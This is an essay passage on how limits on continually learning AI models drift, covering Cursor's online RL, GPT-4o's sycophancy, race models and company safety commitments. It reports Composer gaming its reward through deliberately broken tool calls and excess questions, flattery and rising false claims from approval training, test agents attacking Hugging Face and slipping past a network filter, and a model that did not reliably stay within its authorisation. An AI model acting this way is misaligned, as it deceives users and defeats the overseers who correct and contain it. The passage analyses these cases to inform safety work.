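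The same test would miss a rare harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). That is about 70 people in a group of 100,000. If a new version raised the number by a tenth, to 77, the difference of 7 would be smaller than the dozen or so that chance typically produces between two groups of that size. Detecting the increase reliably would take more than two million people in each group.

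Even a huge A/B test detects only effects that the company measures and that appear during the test. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. If a looser anchor leads CodeBot to help someone write malware, the test counts that person as a satisfied user, and the damage may come months later.

### Ten small loosenings

Suppose the developer adds a safety rule to reject any new setting that lowers CodeBot's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests by more than 2% of its current value. Each setting that passes becomes the baseline for the next test. After ten loosenings that each barely pass, the refusal rate has fallen to about 81.7% of its original value (0.98¹⁰).

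| Loosenings | Refusal rate | Fall from previous setting | Fall from reference model | Nats from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 88.2% | 2% | 2% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 81.4% | 2% | 10% | 0.034 |
| 10 | 73.5% | 2% | 18% | 0.109 |
| 20 | 60.1% | 2% | 33% | 0.310 |

After ten loosenings, CodeBot complies with 26% of the harmful requests, up from 10%, although every change passed the safety rule. The shift would be even harder to notice if KL divergence were measured only from one setting to the next. Those ten divergences add up to only about 0.01 nats, a tenth of the model's total divergence from the reference model, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size of a change.

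Small cuts in the penalty strength add up in the same way. Cutting β by 2% ten times lowers it from 0.25 to about 0.204. This raises the highest compliance rate the anchor allows from 36% to 57% for the request that the reference model refuses 99% of the time and for which users reward compliance with one point. The first cut adds only about two percentage points. If such requests make up a twentieth of the safety test, that cut lowers the average refusal rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which easily passes the 2% rule. Over all ten cuts, the best success rate on the unfamiliar library also rises from 36% to 57%, and this is the change users notice.

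The worst case assumes that all ten changes push in the same direction. A/B testing makes this more likely, because if users like a more compliant CodeBot, the winning changes will tend to be those that make it more compliant. If the changes went in random directions, they would partly cancel out, and ten changes of 2% would typically add up to about 6%.

The developer could avoid this error by comparing every setting with the reference model. The second loosening would already bring the total fall to 4%, so the developer would have to reject it or openly change the rule. Organisations outside AI have had trouble sticking to a fixed comparison like this.

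### How organisations drift towards an accident

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that many large accidents came from ordinary people doing their jobs under pressure to save money. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described work as a space with three boundaries. The firm fails financially past the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and the work becomes unsafe past the third. People keep trying small variations in how they work. Managers push them away from financial failure and they avoid extra effort, so over time the variations move them towards the safety boundary.

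Having several safeguards can make the drift harder to notice, because breaching one of them usually has no visible effect. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had decided its cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined. With CodeBot, one team might loosen the anchor because it expects the release check to catch any bad update. Another might shorten the release check because it expects the anchor to keep updates small. Each change is reasonable only if the other safeguard stays as it was.

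Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, since people tend to adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns help only while someone keeps running them. He preferred to make the boundary explicit and visible to the people working near it. For CodeBot, that favours a stated maximum divergence from the reference model over a general instruction to be careful.

Rasmussen's evidence came largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These investigations cannot show how many organisations faced the same pressure and stayed safe. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. This is evidence that his account is coherent, but not that drift is common.

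The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people's idea of what is safe can shift too. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. The seals had come back damaged from earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to accept the risk because engineers made repeated fixes, including adding heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning. At each review, NASA judged new damage against what it had accepted at the previous one. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that no one was playing "Russian roulette", because engineering analysis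 and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

Investigators described the same pattern after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, this time involving foam that had repeatedly hit the wing. Their report is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The later article *System Effects* adds that every shuttle mission had anomalies, so no single anomaly looked like a warning, which is relevant to a model under constant revision.

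A run of releases with no noticed harm can mislead CodeBot's developer in the same way. Suppose the anchor has become too loose, and each release has a 5% chance of causing harm that someone notices. The developer would still have a 60% chance of seeing no harm in ten releases in a row, and might well take that as proof that the anchor was tight enough.

The comparison with NASA is imperfect. NASA's engineers could examine a burnt seal, while a model that has become slightly too willing to help may leave nothing to inspect. But a company can restore a model's old weights within a day or so, whereas NASA could not restore a lost shuttle. This makes experiments with a model less dangerous, as long as the company notices the problem before the harm is permanent.

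### The limit a company would keep anyway

If CodeBot learns a new library and forgets Python, its developer will lose customers. A company would therefore keep some limit even if it had no interest in safety, and the experiments by Riemer and colleagues roughly indicate how tight that limit might be. In their runs without replay, tightening the limit by raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced learning by 0.9 points and preserved 7.2 points of general ability. Raising β again to 0.1 reduced learning by another 1.1 points and preserved only 1.2 more points of general ability.

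Suppose a company values each point of general ability at some fraction of a point on the new task. Among the four settings they tested:

- It would never choose to have no anchor, because β = 0.001 gives more learning and less forgetting.
- It would choose β = 0.001 if the fraction is below about 0.13.
- It would choose β = 0.01 if the fraction is between about 0.13 and 0.92.
- It would choose β = 0.1 only if the fraction is higher than that.

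A company with many existing customers would probably choose β = 0.01, which blocks 28% of the learning. If safety required β = 0.1, which blocks 72%, product testing would push the company to loosen the anchor, but only until β got near 0.01. Loosening it further would make the product worse because the model would forget more.

Customers also have their own reasons to want release checks and rollback. Some of the startups Gradient Flow describes build regression checks into the update process, because fixing one customer's problem can break something that used to work. A business that relies on a model wants to inspect what the model has learned and undo it if necessary. Developers probably face less commercial pressure to loosen these safeguards than to loosen a tight anchor, at least while the safeguards add little expense or delay.

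Still, commercial self-interest protects a model's skills much more reliably than its values, because a company tests for the failures that its customers complain about. A check that stops CodeBot from forgetting Python may do nothing to stop it from becoming too agreeable, and customers may prefer the more agreeable version.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, updates its Composer model much as CodeBot's developer would. Jackson and colleagues describe the cycle:

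1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from people's sessions with the current version.
2. It turns their reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights to earn more reward, and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

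At five hours a cycle, Cursor could release as many as 33 versions in a week. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error. One programmer would hardly notice gains this small, but a large A/B test can detect them. The gains are also weak evidence of safety, because an edit with a security flaw can stay in the code until somebody finds the flaw.

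Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they taught it when to stay silent. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

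0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, people accepted roughly the same number of suggestions in total and had to dismiss far fewer. This is a real improvement, and a rule against learning from users would have blocked it.

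Cursor intentionally gave Tab an option that earns zero reward. Composer twice learned to use a zero-reward option that Cursor had not intended. The first case involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call never earned a negative reward. Suppose success earns one point, failure loses one, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. Trying earns −0.4 on average and a broken call earns zero, so training favours the broken call. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

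The other episode was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them. Composer would have edited less and less if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

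Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of reward hacking is less likely to go unchallenged with live users, because people who need working code will object when they don't get it. Their argument fits both episodes. But users offer less protection when the result pleases them, as unearned praise or help writing malware would.

### Why delay harms the training itself

A slow review leaves a model with old information and also delays the feedback used to improve it. The standard calculation for improving a model from rewards needs examples of that model's own behaviour. After each update, the existing feedback describes the previous version, so Cursor can only get fresh feedback by releasing the new one. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

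Suppose feedback shows that Tab makes too many suggestions, and an update corrects this. If the developers then train on the same feedback again, they will push the model to make even fewer. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version increases the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

If CodeBot's developer needs 14 days to review each version, it has two poor options. It can pause training during each review and make one update every 14 days, instead of the 67 that a five-hour cycle allows. Or it can keep training on feedback from an older version that resembles the current one less and less. Cursor has not published a measurement of how much learning either option would lose, so the size of the loss is unknown.

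As a compromise, a developer could release unreviewed versions to a small group of volunteers, train on their feedback, and give everyone else only reviewed versions. This would expose fewer people to a bad update. However, Composer's feedback is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, and a small group might not supply enough feedback.

Which limits Cursor uses besides its release check is unclear. Jackson and colleagues don't mention an anchor or an update cap, though Composer may have one or both. They also don't define a significant regression or say whether any of the test suites covers safety. They write that the tests are there in case a new version is worse than the previous one, which suggests that the previous version is the baseline. If so, small losses could build up quickly. With an update every five hours, a score that fell by 0.1% each time would drop by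 about 3% in a week and by more than 80% in a year. Nothing suggests that Composer has declined like this.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI trained each version separately before releasing it, so the model was not learning continually in the strict sense. But OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year, and it chose between candidate versions partly by testing them on users.

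OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct answers, safe answers and answers that people like. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

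Changes that are harmless on their own can combine badly. Suppose, in an invented example, that a flattering answer scores half a point lower than a plain one on the main reward and a full point higher on user feedback. If one change moves 20% of the weight to user feedback, the flattering answer still scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points lower overall. If another change moves a further 20%, it scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points higher. Training therefore discourages flattery after either change alone but encourages it after both. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

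Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than a few testers' impressions and launched the update.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. These accounts could both be true if employees raised the concern but it never reached the formal review.

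OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. Users had complained loudly and immediately, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to act quickly.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was itself too flattering. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding that had come with the behaviour it wanted to remove. The obvious flattery lasted a few days, but a milder form that fewer people complained about lasted for months, as GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

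Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These changes are sensible and address the failure directly, but OpenAI also has to keep to them when a launch matters commercially.

### Renewed interest in user feedback

By late 2025, ChatGPT was under more commercial pressure. GPT-5 was less agreeable than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers because so many users objected to the new model's colder tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while Platformer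 reported that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer.

Altman declared a "code red" in a memo on 1 December, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirms. He asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers (Sam Schechner and colleagues, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Wall Street Journal, reposted in full by Low, 2025).

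OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on such signals, which it collected by asking ChatGPT users, millions of times a day, to choose between two answers. Early versions of the model that relied heavily on this data barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the increase in daily use was a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because the results were so good.

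In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann interprets the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. The Journal's reporting doesn't establish that. OpenAI says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and balances that feedback with expert review. In October it had also changed GPT-5 to produce 65% fewer responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines. So OpenAI was tightening at least one safeguard in the same months that it wanted to make more use of user feedback.

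The memo is good evidence of pressure but much weaker evidence that any limit became looser, because Schechner and colleagues do not report how much weight user feedback had in training before or after the memo. A company can change that weight a little at a time, as it can with β, and the change will often do better in an A/B test.

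## What rivalry between companies does to the limits

Rivalry can make two companies loosen limits that both would rather keep. This depends on how much profit a company gains by loosening them and how much of the resulting harm it bears itself. Even under heavy competition, a company has little reason to loosen a limit that blocks little useful learning. The evidence from real companies is indirect. Some have cited competition when weakening safety promises, but the same companies have also accepted costly delays.

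### Two companies and one limit

Suppose CodeBot's developer has one rival, and each company earns 50 a month when both keep tight limits. If only one company loosens its limits, its model learns more and the company takes 5 of the rival's profit. The looser model also causes expected harm of 8. The company pays 2 of this in legal costs and compensation, and other people bear the remaining 6.

| | Rival stays tight | Rival loosens |
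|---|---|---|
| **Developer stays tight** | 50 each | Developer 45, rival 53 |
| **Developer loosens** | Developer 53, rival 45 | 48 each |

CodeBot's developer earns 3 more by loosening its limits, whether or not the rival does the same. It earns 53 instead of 50 if the rival keeps its limits, and 48 instead of 45 if the rival loosens them. The rival has the same choice, so both loosen and earn 48 each, when both would have earned 50 by keeping their limits. Neither wins any business from the other, and other people bear harm of 12.

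Suppose engineers find a limit that protects just as well but blocks much less learning, so a company that loosens it takes only 1 from its rival. A company that loosens alone then earns 50 + 1 − 2 = 49, less than the 50 it earns if both stay tight. If its rival has already loosened, it earns 49 by staying tight and 48 by loosening. Each company earns more by staying tight whatever its rival does, so both do.

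In this model, a company loosens its limit if the profit it gains exceeds the harm it bears itself. Harm to other people doesn't affect the decision. If loosening brought a gain of 5 and harmed the company by 2, a purely profit-driven company would loosen its limit even if the harm to other people were 600 instead of 6.

The condition also shows why the amount of learning a limit blocks matters so much. Suppose a company gains 1 in profit for each tenth of the possible learning that it unblocks. Removing a limit that blocks half the learning is then worth 5, removing one that blocks a tenth is worth 1, and the company breaks even when the limit blocks 20%. If companies had to bear 6 of the harm instead of 2, they would break even at 60%. Profit lost from customers who leave because a looser model forgets things has to be subtracted, so the gain can be smaller than the extra learning suggests.

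The example assumes that looser limits only move customers from one company to the other. If better learning also brought each company 4 of new business, both would earn 52 after loosening, and neither would want to restore the tighter limits. The harm to other people would be the same.

### Whether rivals can see each other's limits

Companies make this choice repeatedly, so each could keep its limit tight until the other loosens. A company that loosens first earns 53 until its rival notices and follows, and 48 from then on. If it values each month's profit 5% less than the previous month's, loosening doesn't pay as long as the rival notices within nine months. If it values each month's profit 20% less, perhaps because it expects the market to be settled soon, the rival has to notice within two months for loosening not to pay.

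A rival cannot see β the way it can see a price cut or a new product on the day it appears. It might infer a looser anchor from how a model behaves, but better data or more computing power could also improve a model. If the rival never notices, the company that loosened its anchor keeps earning 53. The threat of retaliation is therefore a weaker deterrent against loosening private training settings than against breaking public commitments.

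### Why companies may invest too little in safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, makes the general argument that competition gives AI companies a reason to cut safety work. Companies normally have good reasons to make safe products, because customers pay more for them and unsafe ones lead to lawsuits and regulation. These incentives are weaker in AI, where customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, developers have trouble measuring it themselves, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Competition weakens them further, because when one company cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind unless they cut too.

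A company will cooperate, which here means keeping its limits tight, if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where p is the chance that the rival cooperates. The company earns a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it loosens alone and d if both loosen. In the example above, the left side is 45 + 5p and the right side is 48 + 5p, so loosening wins by 3 however much the companies trust each other.

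Trust matters once a company loses by being the only one to loosen its limits. Suppose some customers leave a company with loose limits while a safer alternative exists, which reduces its earnings from loosening alone by 4, to 49. Cooperation is then better if p is above 75%. Two companies in the same market could both keep their limits tight or both loosen them, depending on what each expects the other to do.

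Askell and colleagues' argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, although latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. To study a pessimistic case, they also treat companies as caring only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. Drug companies also race each other but skimp less on safety, probably because they bear more of the cost when a product fails.

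Continual learning might strengthen the advantage of being first. A model that learns from its users improves as it gains users, which attracts more users and produces more feedback. But a latecomer could copy the better product without repeating the failed updates. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### A race with a single winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

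1. Each of n teams has a skill level, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
2. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

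Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 1 in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

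| What teams know about skill | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own level | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's level | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when there is more enmity (e) between them, and when they have some knowledge of skill rather than none. If everyone's skill is public, a leader that is ahead by Δ can set its safety level no higher than Δ/e. If it were more cautious, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

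This is consistent with the earlier point that seeing each other's limits helps companies cooperate. Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when companies know each other's capabilities, but to retaliate, a company has to know its rivals' limits. Companies can learn from a public leaderboard of model performance how close their rivals are, but very little about how tightly those rivals limit their models.

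The number μ plays the same role as the capability cost in the two-company model. When μ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. With two teams, no information and maximum enmity, doubling μ to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. A limit that reduces capability only slightly has a similar effect, since removing it hardly improves a team's chance of winning.

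The 2013 model has one race with one finish, while coding assistants compete every month and no single update decides the winner, so the percentages are not forecasts. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in an endless race still have a reason to hurry if they are close together. But these companies also have future customers to lose, which the model leaves out.

### Models trained to win an audience

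*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found in simulated markets that training a model to be popular can make it less honest. El and Zou trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion weights, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 training examples and 1,024 test examples.

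For each example, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each picked the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice, and in a second method they also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. They instructed the models to stay truthful. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the new messages for false or harmful content.

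The table shows the results of the second method. The extra wins are percentage points above 50% in direct comparisons with the untrained model.

| Task | Model | Extra wins | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
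| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from two different models. The 4.9% gain in votes was Llama's, and the 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's, from a training method that gained Qwen only 2.4 points. Large percentage increases can also come from a few messages. The 40% rise in Qwen's false sales claims is about four extra pitches in a thousand. El and Zou graded the messages three times, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

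The harms were weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members had an age, sex, education and income but no biography. The models won over this audience at least as well on average. False sales claims and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. They only read the pitches, so false claims about the product carried no penalty. A customer who received the wrong watch case might return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that feedback from real people could discourage some of this dishonesty.

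The experiments are better evidence about optimising for approval than about rivalry. A company with no competitors could train its model on customer reactions and get the same result. Competition matters because it makes a small gain in approval more valuable. El and Zou used no anchor, so they don't show how much harm one would have prevented. They cite research by Kaczér and colleagues in which KL penalties reduced misaligned behaviour but lowered performance, a trade-off that would tempt a company to loosen the penalties.

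### Whether rivals would outcompete a model that learns only from notes

CodeBot's developer could freeze the model's weights and let it learn only through written notes. But a rival that used notes and also updated its model's weights could build a better product and take CodeBot's customers.

The pressure to loosen the limits would depend on the work. A company that kept them would lose little on preferences that users can state. Where notes capture only about half of what new weights would, as on several of the LaMP tasks, the loss is worth 5 in profit at the exchange rate used above, which is more than the 2 of harm that the company bears. The loss could be larger for skills that take months of practice, such as research. Almost every language model product relies on notes today, so companies have not really begun to compete on updating weights.

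### Safety promises that companies weakened

There is no public record of a company relaxing a numerical limit on how far or how fast a deployed model may learn. This is weak evidence that companies would keep such limits, because few companies update a language model's weights after release, and Cursor, which does, has published no such limit.

The nearest case is Anthropic's promise about training and releasing new models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not meet them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.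 In a statement that Firstpost quotes, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry can weaken a safety commitment, although a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for an unpopular decision. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, particularly if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still saw the change as a broken promise. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, and critics were still faulting Anthropic in the autumn for abandoning the pledge.

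In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. One company's carelessness could therefore loosen another's limits, as in the two-company model, but the announcement would at least make the change visible.

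These cases apply only partly to update limits. A company that promised to stop developing new models could lose its place in the market, while an anchor that blocks 5% of the learning would hurt it far less, so the pressure to loosen the anchor should be weaker. But while readers could compare two versions of Anthropic's policy on the day the new one came out, nobody outside CodeBot's developer would know if β fell from 0.25 to 0.2.

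### Delays that companies accepted

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 despite their rivalry. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while being tested on their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in training got around a network filter. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

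Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This looks like a release check that worked, even with a product launch at stake.

In the two-company model, an incident like the Hugging Face attack raises the harm that a company expects to bear itself. If that harm rises from 2 to more than 5, tightening the limits becomes the profitable choice. But the attack was conspicuous, and OpenAI could trace it to its own agents. CodeBot could gradually become less willing to refuse without ever causing an incident that anyone connects to a looser anchor.

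On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay did not follow an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

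Outsiders cannot verify how much Anthropic gave up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

The same post quotes a more useful document, the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the warning is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believes its safeguards have a real commercial cost, as the two-company model assumes.

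Competition can also reward caution. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the effect is usually good but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to get hired. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own account. Recruits also can't favor a company for placing a tight limit on its models' learning unless they can find out about the limit.

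An agreement among US companies would still leave out their rivals abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks from advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks reducing the risks that far would probably require an international agreement. A company can more easily keep an update limit on its own if the limit uses up little of its lead.

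The delays are also weaker evidence about rate limits than they seem. Anthropic has introduced a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Two weeks is a modest delay for a model that takes months to build. The same wait after every update would slow Cursor far more, because it can release one every few hours, and the slowdown would last as long as the product was on sale.

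## What holds the limits in place

Customers, regulators and outside evaluators can all make it harder for a company to loosen its limits, but none yet keeps a continually learning chatbot close to its tested version. Businesses can buy a version that doesn't change, but that does little for people using the version that learns. Laws bind a company's rivals too, though the clearest rules for changing models cover medical devices and other high-risk systems. Outside evaluators could check private settings such as β, but for now they need companies to give them access.

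### Fixed versions for business customers

A business that builds software on a model usually wants the model to keep behaving the same way. Its code may depend on answers in an exact format, and its engineers have adjusted their instructions to suit one model. AI developers therefore sell fixed versions. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and to give any update a new name. Google says its stable models usually don't change, and recommends them for most production apps. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI recommends its named models for production over "chat-latest", a label that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses.

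Businesses want this because changing models takes work. *When the Model Retires* (2026) measured how much code open-source projects rewrote when a developer withdrew the model they relied on. Projects that only sent prompts changed a median of 6 lines. Those with agents, which can use tools, changed 63, and those that had trained their own version of the model changed 693, because their training didn't carry over to the replacement.

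Counting lines leaves out the time spent testing. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, and that a more organised process later cut this to a couple of weeks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products that has to change models about once a year. At two weeks per change, yearly changes take up about 4% of the year, and monthly changes would take up 46%. Small updates would need less rewriting, but someone would still have to test them.

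Even testing can miss changes that matter. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a new model version scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor at following instructions under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under looser scoring. A customer whose software needs an exact format would notice a problem that other customers would not. The paper also cites measurements in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions on which a model had reliably changed.

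Fixed versions of a model can still change in behaviour. Anthropic warns that changes to the systems around a model, such as its safety filters, can slightly alter its behaviour even when the weights stay the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The fix changed how the products behaved but not their names, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

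Fixed versions also expire. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company withdraws a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. The company can act faster for safety or legal reasons. The GPT-5 version dated August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, about 16 months later.

A fixed version is the tightest possible limit on learning for as long as it lasts. It should survive competition, because if one company broke its promise of stability, its customers could move to a rival that kept the same promise.

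But the promise applies only to that version. CodeBot's developer could sell a frozen model to banks and loosen the anchor on the model everyone else uses. The customers who test most carefully would have little reason to complain, because they wouldn't be using the model that changes.

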